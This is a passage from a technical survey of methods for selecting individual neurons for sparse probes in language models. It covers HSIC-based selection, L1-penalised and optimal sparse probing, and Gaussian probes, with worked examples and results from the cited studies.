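There are far too many possible groups to score, so Song and colleagues used a greedy procedure, BAHSIC, that starts with every variable and discards the least useful ones. It can be applied to units as follows.

1. Standardise each unit. Put all the units in a set S and start an empty list.
2. Set the kernel width to γ = 1/(2d), where d is one less than the number of units in S.
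3. For each unit in S, compute the HSIC between the label and all the other units in S together.
4. Find the 10% of units whose absence leaves HSIC highest. Remove them from S and add them to the end of the list.
5. Go back to step 2 until S is empty. The last k units on the list are the selection.

Removing more units per round is faster but risks losing relevant ones. Song and colleagues found 10% a good compromise. Step 2 is necessary because distances between tokens grow with the number of units, so a kernel width that suits two units would make every pair of tokens look completely dissimilar when the kernel covers thousands. Anyone who knows what kind of non-linearity to expect can fix the kernel in advance and skip this step.

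The forward version, FOHSIC, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the unit that raises HSIC most. It is faster, but it picks the first unit using only single-unit scores. In the XOR example those scores are all zero, so FOHSIC has no basis for picking either neuron first, and the second neuron raises HSIC only after the first is in the set.

With a linear kernel on the activations, the kernel matrix of a group is the sum of its members' matrices, so the group's HSIC is the sum of their individual scores. Forward and backward selection therefore both return the units with the largest |Δ| (after standardising), and one pass is enough. HSIC reflects how units combine only if the kernel is non-linear.

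Backward elimination has a weakness too, because the other units in the kernel dilute the effect of a relevant pair. Suppose there are D independent neurons with values ±1, two of which form an XOR pair while the rest are irrelevant. With γ = 1/(2D), the HSIC of the full set is roughly 0.37/D², which is 0.0008 for 22 neurons and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ for 8,192. An irrelevant neuron will also correlate slightly with the label by chance, which typically contributes about 0.37/(Dn) on n tokens. The pair therefore stands out in the first round only if n is at least comparable to D. If the pair survives, it becomes easier to detect as D shrinks. Real neurons are neither independent nor two-valued, so these figures are only a guide.

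### The 2007 experiments

Song and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial data sets with 22 variables each. Two variables were related to the label and the other 20 were Gaussian noise. The number of observations ranged from 40 to 400. They scored each method by the median rank it gave the two relevant variables, averaged over 10 runs.

The first data set had the XOR pattern. BAHSIC found both variables even in small samples, as did RELIEF, an older method based on nearest neighbours. FOHSIC, Pearson's correlation and mutual information all failed. The second data set had four classes, three of them along a line. BAHSIC, FOHSIC and mutual information succeeded at every sample size, while correlation needed a large sample. The third had a continuous label, x₁ · exp(−x₁² − x₂²) plus noise. Both HSIC methods quickly converged on the right variables, while correlation and mutual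 information did only slightly better than random. These results confirm that BAHSIC can find an XOR pair among 20 distractors, but finding one among 8,190 is a much harder problem.

The second experiment used 30 real data sets, of which 21 had two classes, six had more than two, and three had a continuous label. Each method chose five variables. A support vector machine (a standard classifier) with a Gaussian kernel then predicted the labels from those variables in 10-fold cross-validation. The table shows the error rates in per cent for some of the data sets on which the methods differed.

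| Data set | BAHSIC | FOHSIC | Correlation | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| covertype | 26.3 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 26.7 |
| gisette | 12.4 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 50.0 |
| arcene | 22.0 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| adult | 24.8 | 24.4 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| vehicle | 36.4 | 48.7 | 42.8 | 45.8 |
| segment | 28.6 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 27.1 |

Song and colleagues summarised the two-class results by taking each method's distance from the lowest error on each data set, squaring the distances, adding them up and taking the square root. BAHSIC did best with 11.2, followed by FOHSIC (14.8), correlation (19.7) and RELIEF (25.9). Mutual information scored 48.6. Because the distances are squared, a few large failures account for most of a score. Without the covertype data set, FOHSIC would be ahead of BAHSIC, at 9.3 against 11.2. Covertype also doesn't show that variables have to be judged together, because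 mutual information, which scores them singly, did almost as well as BAHSIC there. The vehicle data are better evidence for judging variables together. On most of the 30 data sets, the two HSIC methods were within about a percentage point of each other.

The last experiment used brain recordings (EEG) from five people imagining two kinds of movement. BAHSIC chose the five most informative frequencies from each person's average power spectrum. Song and colleagues then rebuilt the signal from these frequencies and their neighbours and passed it to a standard classification method. They compared this approach with a hand-chosen band of 8–40 Hz and two methods designed for such recordings. BAHSIC had the lowest error for two people and the second lowest for two more, though often by margins smaller than the variation between repetitions. For the fifth person, its error was 9.0%, against 6.0%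 for the hand-chosen band.

They also computed HSIC for every possible frequency band. HSIC peaked at about 12 Hz, with a weaker peak at about 22 Hz, the two rhythms that earlier work had linked to imagined movement. Researchers who select neurons seldom have such outside knowledge to check their choices against.

### The cost for a layer of neurons

For a layer of 8,192 neurons, step 3 takes 8,192 HSIC evaluations in the first round, about 7,373 in the second, and so on. The total is about 8,192/0.1, or 82,000. Removing one neuron per round would take 33.6 million evaluations. Each evaluation uses an n × n kernel matrix, so with 10,000 tokens the whole run processes about 8 trillion matrix entries for one concept.

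Song and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps the computation per entry small. The squared distance between two tokens is a sum over units, so the program can compute it once and subtract (xⱼ − xⱼ′)² to leave out unit j. A modern GPU should then process one layer for one concept in minutes. A survey of 100 concepts in 32 layers would take 3,200 such runs.

Keeping only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would cut each run to about 10,000 evaluations. But both neurons of an XOR pair have a mean difference of zero, so this filter would tend to discard the neurons that justify using BAHSIC.

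### HSIC Lasso and redundant units

BAHSIC does not penalize choosing units that duplicate one another. Suppose a neuron takes the values ±1 and always equals the label. With γ = 1/4, its HSIC is 0.32. Adding an exact copy of the neuron provides no new information but raises the HSIC to 0.43, because the copy doubles the squared distance between tokens with different labels.

Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2019), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, deal with this by turning the selection into a regression. (The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.) Their method, HSIC Lasso, gives each unit its own centred kernel matrix K̄ⱼ = HKⱼH and tries to reproduce the centred label matrix L̄ = HLH as a weighted sum of these. It minimises

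½‖L̄ − Σ αⱼK̄ⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying out the first term gives

½ HSIC(y, y) − Σ αⱼ HSIC(xⱼ, y) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ HSIC(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with HSIC here meaning tr(KHLH), without the usual divisor. The first part is constant. The second rewards units that depend on the label, and the third penalises giving weight to units that depend on each other. For two identical units, the objective depends only on the sum of their weights, so the second copy can't improve it. If one is slightly better than the other, it tends to take all the weight. The problem is convex, meaning that any local optimum is also a global one, so the result doesn't depend on a greedy sequence of choices.

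Yamada and colleagues compared this with greedy forward selection by HSIC on four image data sets and two gene-activity data sets, which each had 100 to 210 samples and 2,400 to 11,340 variables. Each method chose 50 variables. The redundancy score in the table is proportional to the average absolute correlation between the chosen variables.

| Data set | Accuracy, HSIC Lasso | Accuracy, forward HSIC | Redundancy, HSIC Lasso | Redundancy, forward HSIC |
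| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AR10P (images) | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.196 | 0.350 |
| PIE10P (images) | 0.971 | 0.908 | 0.135 | 0.285 |
| PIX10P (images) | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.177 | 0.348 |
| ORL10P (images) | 0.938 | 0.788 | 0.192 | 0.225 |
| TOX (genes) | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.382 | 0.396 |
| CLL-SUB (genes) | 0.768 | 0.732 | 0.344 | 0.352 |

HSIC Lasso was more accurate on all six datasets. It also roughly halved redundancy on three of the image sets, but redundancy hardly changed on the gene data, so lower redundancy can't fully explain the higher accuracy.

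HSIC Lasso can't find an XOR pair, because each kernel matrix covers one unit and HSIC(xⱼ, y) is zero for both neurons. Giving them weight can only increase the objective, so both weights end up at zero. Yamada and colleagues got good results on an artificial label with an interaction, x₁ · exp(2x₂) + x₃² plus noise, but there each variable also has some relationship with the label by itself. The choice between BAHSIC and HSIC Lasso is therefore partly a guess about whether duplicated units or units that work only in combination are the bigger problem. In a language model, duplication seems more likely to be the bigger problem.

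### When adding a useful unit lowers HSIC

BAHSIC looks for the group with the highest HSIC, on the assumption that this group contains every unit that matters. *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* (Liu and Ruan, 2024) proves that this assumption can be false even with unlimited data and a perfect search.

Their counterexample has a balanced label and two neurons, all at ±1. Neuron 1 equals the label with probability (1 + Δ₁)/2 and neuron 2 with probability (1 + Δ₂)/2, where Δ₁ > Δ₂ > 0, and their errors are independent. (These Δs measure reliability. For a neuron at ±1, the mean difference is twice as large.) With the Gaussian kernel and the label kernel yy′,

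HSIC of neuron 1 = Δ₁²(1 − e^(−4γ))/2

HSIC of both = (Δ₁² + Δ₂²)(1 − e^(−8γ))/4

Neuron 1 alone scores higher than the pair whenever e^(−4γ) < (Δ₁² − Δ₂²)/(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). Suppose γ = 1, and neuron 1 matches the label on 90% of tokens and neuron 2 on 80%. Neuron 1 alone has an HSIC of 0.31, and adding neuron 2 lowers the score to 0.25. Neuron 2 carries information about the label, but its errors also make tokens with the same label less similar, and here that effect is larger.

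In this example, leaving out neuron 2 makes the probabilities worse but doesn't change accuracy. With neuron 1 alone, the probability that its prediction is right is always 90%. With both neurons, that probability is 97% when they agree and 69% when they don't, so the best yes/no guess follows neuron 1 either way. With three neurons, leaving some out can reduce accuracy too. If we add another neuron that is right on 80% of tokens, also with independent errors, then following neuron 1 unless both of the others disagree with it is right 92.8% of the time, yet the HSIC of all three is only 0.18.

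The theorem applies when the activation kernel is a weighted mixture of Gaussian kernels of different widths, a class that includes the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The label kernel can be a function of yy′ or of |y − y′| that gives equal labels a higher similarity than different ones. For any such kernels, there is some distribution on which maximising HSIC fails. Widening the kernel changes which distributions cause the failure but doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 1/4, the pair above doesn't cause a failure, but adding a second neuron that is right on 75% of tokens would still lower the score. Liu and Ruan prove a similar result for methods that give each variable a continuous weight instead of choosing a subset.

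This problem affects normal use of BAHSIC less than it may seem to, because BAHSIC returns a ranking and the user decides how many units to keep. In the example with γ = 1, neurons 1 and 2 together have an HSIC of 0.25, while neuron 1 and an irrelevant neuron have only 0.16, so elimination would drop the irrelevant neuron first. However, the result rules out using the peak of HSIC to decide how many units a concept needs.

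Liu and Ruan contrast this approach with minimising conditional dependence, which looks for a group of variables such that, once their values are known, the remaining variables add no information about the label. Such a group would include both neurons of an XOR pair. The method has to invert kernel matrices, which takes much more computation than computing HSIC. The counterexample doesn't apply to HSIC Lasso, which fits a regression instead of maximising the dependence of a group.

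### HSIC inside neural networks

Researchers have applied HSIC to the internals of language models, but mostly to whole layers or to a model's performance. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used it to test published circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network, here a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, that supposedly carries out a particular task. If a circuit contains everything relevant to its task, then the scores of a model without it should be independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues therefore measured the HSIC between the two models' scores across examples. A circuit passes if a permutation test finds no significant dependence.

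Two artificial circuits, which the experimenters knew to be complete, passed with p = 1.000. Of four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers, only the induction circuit passed (p = 0.669). It continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The circuits for identifying indirect objects (p = 0.01), completing Python documentation (p = 0.01) and choosing a later year (p below 0.001) failed. Passing is weak evidence, because a test can also miss a dependence when there is too little data. The induction test used 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their test misses real dependence.

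The raw HSIC values show why a significance test was necessary. To three decimals, HSIC was 0.001 for the induction circuit, which passed the test, and 0.000 for the later-year circuit, which failed most clearly. HSIC depends on the scale of the variables and on the kernels, so its size means little outside a single comparison. Normalised HSIC reduces this problem by dividing by √(HSIC(x, x) · HSIC(y, y)), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) applies it to a network that predicts how a scene will change, measuring how strongly the network's visual tokens depend on the true positions of particles as more of the tokens are dropped at random.

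In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 360 versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model saved during its training. They measured the HSIC between a layer's activations and labels such as "true statement" or "toxic", as a substitute for mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. The layer's dependence on the labels rose throughout training. Its dependence on the first layer's activations rose and then fell, which they interpret as fitting followed by compression. Unlike mutual information, HSIC depends on the scale of the activations when the kernel is fixed, so growing or shrinking activations could produce part of such a trend.

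Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, used an HSIC-like score to detect made-up answers. They compared the activation vectors, in a middle layer, of up to 20 key tokens from the question and as many from the model's answer, and flagged the answer if the score was low. Their average AUROC over six models and four data sets was about 29% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative that needs only one generated answer.

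It is less clear that the score measures dependence between question and answer. HSIC needs paired observations, and there is no natural way to pair a question's key tokens with an answer's. Chatterjee and colleagues also changed the unbiased formula to work with fewer than four tokens. With two tokens on each side, their score is a quarter of the similarity between the question tokens times the similarity between the answer tokens, with no comparison between question and answer. With 20 tokens and no dependence, its expected value is still about 5% of the product of the average similarities. The method may work partly because made-up answers differ from other answers in how similar their tokens are to each other.

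*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) also uses HSIC Lasso, in this case to explain networks that process graphs. It takes a node and its neighbours, treats the network's predictions for them as labels, and selects the input variables on which those predictions depend most. The same method could select neurons if neurons replaced the input variables and a concept's labels replaced the predictions.

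A literature search found no study that ranks the individual neurons of a language model by HSIC. Recent work on concept neurons uses other scores. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity, then scores the neuron by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the positive examples. The unit in the earlier ten-token example would score 0.77. *NEAT* (2025) ranks neurons by how much removing each one changes the likelihood of words that stand for the concept. Both methods score neurons one at a time. It is still an open question whether trained language models contain many groups of neurons that only a joint, non-linear score would reveal.

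## Training a probe on only k units

HSIC and the single-unit scores choose units without training a probe. The other approach builds the limit on k into the probe's training, so a unit stays in only if it helps the classifier. This tends to remove near-duplicates, which scoring units one at a time can't do. However, the selection then depends on the type of probe and how it is trained.

### L1-penalised logistic regression

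The simplest method adds a penalty to logistic regression. Let tᵢ be +1 if token i has the concept and −1 if not, and let sᵢ be the probe's output for that token. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−tᵢsᵢ)) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force λ, however small the weight already is. If pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ the 0/1 label, the weight of unit j ends up at exactly zero whenever

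|(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ| < λ

The left side measures how closely the unit's activation follows the probe's remaining errors. A near-duplicate of a unit already in the probe has few errors left to explain, so it tends to be left out. An L2 penalty, which adds up wⱼ² instead of |wⱼ|, rarely produces exact zeros because its pull toward zero weakens as the weight shrinks.

λ controls the number of units only indirectly. To get exactly k, a researcher can raise λ until k weights remain, or train one probe and keep the k largest weights. The two routes can give different units. At a very high λ no unit is in the probe, every pᵢ equals n₊/n, and the left side of the condition comes to n₊n₋|Δ|/n². As λ falls, the first unit to enter is therefore the one with the largest mean difference. But in a probe with hundreds of units, the largest weight may belong to a different one, since each weight depends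 on which other units are present.

Gurnee and colleagues used the second approach, then trained a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons, as they did for all their selection methods. Retraining is important here because the penalty has shrunk the remaining weights. The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations, since a unit whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and so incurs ten times the penalty.

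Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used an L1 penalty to look for neurons that predict hallucinations (plausible but false answers). They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote its answer, and trained one probe on all the model's MLP neurons. They selected about 35 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that neurons chosen this way predict hallucinations, but found that most had close substitutes among the neurons left out.

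### Adaptive thresholding

Gurnee and colleagues proposed adaptive thresholding, which shrinks the probe in stages. It starts with all the neurons in a layer, or a large filtered set, and trains a logistic regression with L1 and L2 penalties. It then keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, retrains on those alone, and repeats until k is as small as the user wants.

Retraining after each removal helps when units overlap. Suppose neurons A and B are identical and a third neuron, C, is less useful than A. An L2 penalty splits the weight between A and B, so they might get 0.5 each while C gets 0.6. Keeping only the neuron with the largest weight would select C. Removing one neuron at a time drops A or B first. After retraining, the remaining copy has a weight of about 1.0, so the last step keeps it and removes C.

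The method is still greedy, because a neuron that drops out never returns. Its main advantage is that one run produces a probe for every k on the schedule. If k halves each time, going from 1,024 neurons to one takes 11 fits. Gurnee and colleagues used it to sweep k from 256 down to 1 when they studied how model size affects the number of neurons a concept needs.

### Optimal sparse probing

Both of these methods can miss the best set of k units. Optimal sparse probing finds it and proves that no other set is better. It uses a support vector machine with the hinge loss, which penalises a token unless the probe gets it right by a margin of at least 1. Leaving out class weights, the probe minimises

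Σ max(0, 1 − tᵢsᵢ) + (1/2γ) Σ wⱼ²

with at most k non-zero weights. A large γ means a weak L2 penalty.

Let m be a list of zeros and ones, with mⱼ = 1 if the probe may use unit j, and let cost(m) be the lowest value that a probe restricted to those units can reach. Computing cost(m) for one set is easy. The hard part is avoiding having to do it for every set. A standard result in optimisation (duality) helps, because it allows us to write

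cost(m) = max over α of [ g(α) − (γ/2) Σ mⱼ (xⱼᵀα)² ]

Here xⱼ is unit j's column of activations, α has one entry per token, and g doesn't depend on m. For any fixed α, the expression in brackets is linear in m. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so a tangent to cost(m) lies below it everywhere. Fitting the probe on one set of units gives the best α for that set, and this α defines a tangent that gives a lower bound on the cost of every other set.

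In an example with three units, A, B and C, and k = 1, fitting a probe on A gives a loss of 0.40 and slopes of −0.3, −0.5 and −0.2 for A, B and C. Swapping A for B changes the tangent by +0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the loss for B is at least 0.20 and B might be better than A. Swapping A for C changes it by +0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, so the loss for C is at least 0.50, which rules C out. If fitting a probe on B then gives a loss of 0.35, this proves that B is the best unit without fitting a probe on C.

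With thousands of units, the algorithm collects tangents (the "cutting planes"), which together give a lower bound on the objective value for each set of k units. An integer-programming solver finds the set where this bound is smallest. The algorithm then fits a probe on that set, adds the new tangent and repeats. The solver's minimum is a lower bound on the best possible objective value, and the value for the best probe so far is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds meet or come within a chosen tolerance. *Sparse Regression* (2019) gives pseudo-code for this loop and credits the general scheme to Duran and Grossmann. The loop must end because there are finitely many sets and each new tangent rules out the current set unless that set is optimal. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) proves this for regression.

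Bertsimas, who also co-wrote the sparse probing paper, developed the version for classification with Pauphilet and Van Parys in *Sparse Classification* (2017). They report finding optimal solutions within minutes for data with tens of thousands of examples and variables. On a gene data set, their sparse logistic regression used 50 genes and their sparse SVM used 30, while the Lasso used 171 for similar accuracy.

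### What the proof of optimality covers

The proof covers only the units that enter the search. Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed the search in each layer to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences. Fifty neurons have about 540 million subsets of eight, while a full layer of their largest model, with 16,384 neurons, has about 1.3 × 10²⁹. If the best set includes a neuron ranked 51st, the algorithm can't find that set.

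The proof also holds only for the chosen value of γ. Gurnee and colleagues note that the L2 penalty often has to be fairly strong for the algorithm to finish quickly. This is because the slopes contain a factor of γ, so a weak penalty makes the tangents steep and their lower bounds on distant sets too low to rule out many of them. But a stronger penalty can change which set is optimal. With balanced class weights and an extremely strong penalty, all the probe's weights are tiny and every token lies inside the margin, so the search returns the k units with the largest |Δ|, the same units that the simplest score selects.

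Gurnee and colleagues also stopped each run after 60 seconds, and runs often reached this limit, especially at larger k. A run that stops early can return the best set it has found, but without proof that that set is optimal.

Finally, a set that minimises the loss on the selection set may not be the right one. Bertsimas and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data, where they knew the relevant variables. It recovered all of them and no others once the number of examples passed a threshold. Below the threshold, it took a long time and returned the wrong variables. They proved, under assumptions about how the data are generated, that the threshold is at most proportional to k · log(d − k), with a factor that rises with the noise. For k = 8, increasing d from 50 candidates to 16,384 multiplies this expression by about 2.6.

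### Averaging over a span of tokens

All these methods need one row of activations per example. To probe for properties of a single word, Gurnee and colleagues used the activations at one token, such as the last token of a compound word. To probe for the language of a text, the programming language of a file or the source of a document, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens. This turned about 14 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings into 28,084 examples.

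Averaging activations over a passage can make a weak unit look strong. Suppose a unit's activation is normally distributed and only 0.1 standard deviations higher on French tokens than on others. On single tokens, its AUROC is 0.53, barely better than chance. If the tokens varied independently, averaging 512 of them would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of 22.6, which would widen the gap to 2.3 standard deviations and raise the AUROC to about 0.95. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real improvement is smaller, but a unit that hardly distinguishes French tokens from English ones can still score high on passages.

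Averaging also hides which tokens a unit responded to, as in the earlier example of French nouns and verbs. If we take the maximum instead, a few stray activations can obscure the difference between languages, because a unit that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 99.4% of 512-token passages.

Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this by recording the activation on every token for the neurons they studied closely. They also skipped the first 50 tokens of each code file, which often contain a licence notice instead of code. For natural language, they acknowledge that the parliamentary texts are similar in style and topic, so a probe may detect style or topic rather than the language itself.

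### Comparing the methods

Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of selecting neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used over 100 concepts from ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. For every model, concept and layer, each method selected one to eight neurons, and a logistic regression on those neurons predicted the concept on a test set. The table gives the F1 of the best layer, averaged over models and concepts. The comparison did not include adaptive thresholding.

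| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

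No method did better than mean difference at selecting a single neuron, and mean difference took about 0.5% as long as optimal sparse probing. With more neurons, the methods that consider them jointly did better, but never by more than 0.016. L1 was the worst of the informed methods at k = 1 and the best from k = 6 onward. This fits how L1 selected neurons, which was by the size of their weights in a dense probe. The neuron with the largest weight need not be the best single neuron, but a set of neurons with large weights should contain fewer duplicates.

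The "optimal" method didn't come first, which is unsurprising because it minimised a regularised hinge loss on the selection set, not F1 on the test set, and chose from 50 neurons while the other methods could use 1,024. Its average runtime was also close to the 60-second limit. At k = 1, it is enough to fit a probe to each neuron and keep the best.

The comparison doesn't test how well a non-linear score could select neurons, because it used a mean-difference filter and a linear final probe. In the largest model, 1,024 neurons passed the filter, about 6% of a layer, and optimal sparse probing could choose from 50, or 0.3%. A fairer test would score every neuron in a few small models and finish with a probe that can use non-linear patterns.

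Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast scores to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal method to improve and verify the result. This means using mean difference for speed, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k, and optimal probing when a guarantee is worth the time. The approach seems reasonable for linear detectors, but the second stage can't recover anything the first discarded.

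### How good are random neurons?

The random baseline is surprisingly high. A probe that always predicted "present" would have an average F1 of about 0.33, given the share of positive examples in each data set. A probe on one random neuron averaged 0.573, and a probe on eight averaged 0.755. Compared with random selection, choosing neurons carefully raised F1 by 0.26 at k = 1 but only about 0.15 at k = 8.

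The experimental design may partly explain why random neurons catch up as their number grows. Gurnee and colleagues say the mean-difference filter applies to all experiments, so the "random" neurons were probably random members of the top 1,024. Reporting the best layer also raises the scores, probably most for random neurons, whose results depend more on luck. But later studies without such a filter found the same pattern.

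Selection makes a clear difference even with very few neurons. In six models, Gao and colleagues compared the neurons they selected, at most 0.035% of a model's total, with the same number of random ones. On trivia questions, the selected neurons detected hallucinations with 70.1–83.6% accuracy, against 56.1–68.4% for the random ones. Gao and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent across models and settings, but on questions about things that don't exist, the selected neurons of Llama-3.1-8B were 43.1% accurate, below the random neurons' 50.6%.

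Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, used more careful controls at much larger values of k. They tried to predict whether the model was about to give a false answer, using the last token of the prompt, which is part of the standard formatting after the question. They scored neurons by mean difference, but replaced the activation σ(g) · u of a gated neuron with σ(g) · u − g and multiplied the result by the length of the neuron's output weights. They selected as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, about 4,000, and measured the AUROC of a linear probe.

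| Neurons | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low scores, high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The bottom two rows show that the score separates informative neurons from uninformative ones. But random neurons did slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models. This is likely because the score rates each neuron separately, and many of the top-ranked neurons in the later layers seem to carry overlapping information.

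Derogar Odolou and colleagues then tested budgets from 4 to 256 neurons on two other question sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. This time each random set had the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set, so a method couldn't beat the random sets just by choosing a good layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and budget, and their advantage was largest at the smallest budgets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and never for Qwen.

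Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. Their probes detected hallucinations in four models with AUROCs of 0.77–0.86, but the signal was distributed and redundant. We can therefore learn little about the chosen neurons from a k-sparse probe's good performance unless we compare it with probes trained on k random neurons, preferably from the same layers. If the random sets do equally well, the probe may still be a useful detector, but its neurons are not special.

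### A Gaussian probe

Another way to avoid training a new probe for every set of units is to train one probe that can be restricted to any subset of them. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) built such a probe from Gaussian distributions in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They use "intrinsic probing" to mean searching for where a representation holds information, rather than only testing whether it does.

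For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a Gaussian with mean μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ to the activation vectors of words with that value. Bayes' rule then gives

p(v | x) ∝ p(v) · N(x; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

The probe for a subset of units uses only their entries in μᵥ and their rows and columns in Σᵥ, so it needs no retraining. This makes greedy selection practical, which adds whichever unit most improves the probability of the correct labels on held-out data. Choosing 50 of 768 units this way would otherwise take 37,175 training runs. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used a Bayesian prior to keep the covariance matrices usable when there were more units than examples. They fitted the Gaussians on one part of the data, selected units on a second and reported results on a third.

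This probe isn't linear, so it can distinguish two values of a concept even when a unit's activation has the same mean for both, as in the earlier example, as long as the variances differ. It can even use an XOR pair, since the two neurons are positively correlated when the concept is absent and negatively correlated when it is present. But neither neuron is informative on its own, so the greedy search would not favor either as its first pick.

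Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed for grammatical properties in 36 languages. The units were the 768 coordinates of the final layer of multilingual BERT, an early transformer, and the coordinates of fastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word. About 35 units captured most of the available information in BERT, and about 10 did in fastText. It isn't surprising that the information was spread over dozens of units, since they are coordinates of a layer's output and not MLP neurons.

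They preferred mutual information to accuracy because any probe can have a decent accuracy just by guessing the most common value, if that value is common enough. For Latin, the average accuracy was slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value would have achieved 65%, and the mutual information was roughly zero.

The method's weak point is its Gaussian assumption, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge probably doesn't hold. On some properties, their estimate of the mutual information fell as they added units, although adding units can never lower the true value. The assumption would fit ReLU neurons even less well, because they are exactly zero on many tokens. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) proposed a successor that treats the choice of units as a hidden variable.

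### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking of units by how well a probe performs with the top k. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A method with a better classifier can score higher even if it selects worse units.

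They tested this by pairing each of seven unit rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. The rankings were the weight-based ranking of Dalvi and colleagues, the Gaussian ranking and a ranking by mean difference, each in normal and reversed order, plus a random order. The experiment covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT, and the probes used up to 150 of the 768 units.

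In almost half of the cases, every normal ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse, as one would hope. In the rest, the probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with random or reversed units beat the linear probe with its own top units. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe beat it even with random or reversed units. For small sets of units, the linear probe also did better with the Gaussian method's units than with its own.

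Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word type a random label and tested how well the probes could learn these labels. The Gaussian probe learned them better, so its high accuracy on real properties is weaker evidence about the units.

Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as a partial answer. If a set of units is provably the best one for a given probe, the probe can't be compensating for a poor choice of units. This argument holds only where optimality is proven, and only for that probe, since other units might work better with a different classifier. A simpler defence of their comparison is that all six methods end with the same kind of logistic regression, so differences between rows of the table come from the selection. A linear probe on eight neurons also has little capacity to memorise.

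Neither defence addresses Antverg and Belinkov's other objection, that a unit may carry information the network doesn't use. To test for use, they changed the top-ranked units and looked at the word the model then predicted. Setting units to zero did little, and in layer 2 they could zero about 400 of the 768 units without affecting the output. Shifting each unit towards its average for a different value of the property worked better, with larger shifts for higher-ranked units. A shift counted as successful if it changed only that property, for example turning "makes" into "made". The table shows the success rates for layer 12 at the point where adding more units stopped helping, with the number of units in brackets.

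| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that mean difference tends to select units that the model uses, although it was usually the weakest ranking for probing. I think the design suggests a less favorable interpretation.

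Each shift is proportional to the unit's mean difference, so ranking by mean difference picks the units that the intervention moves furthest. This accounts for some of the ranking's advantage. Zeroing units avoids this bias, and it showed no clear difference between the rankings. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as the mean-difference ranking.

### Selection methods in 2026

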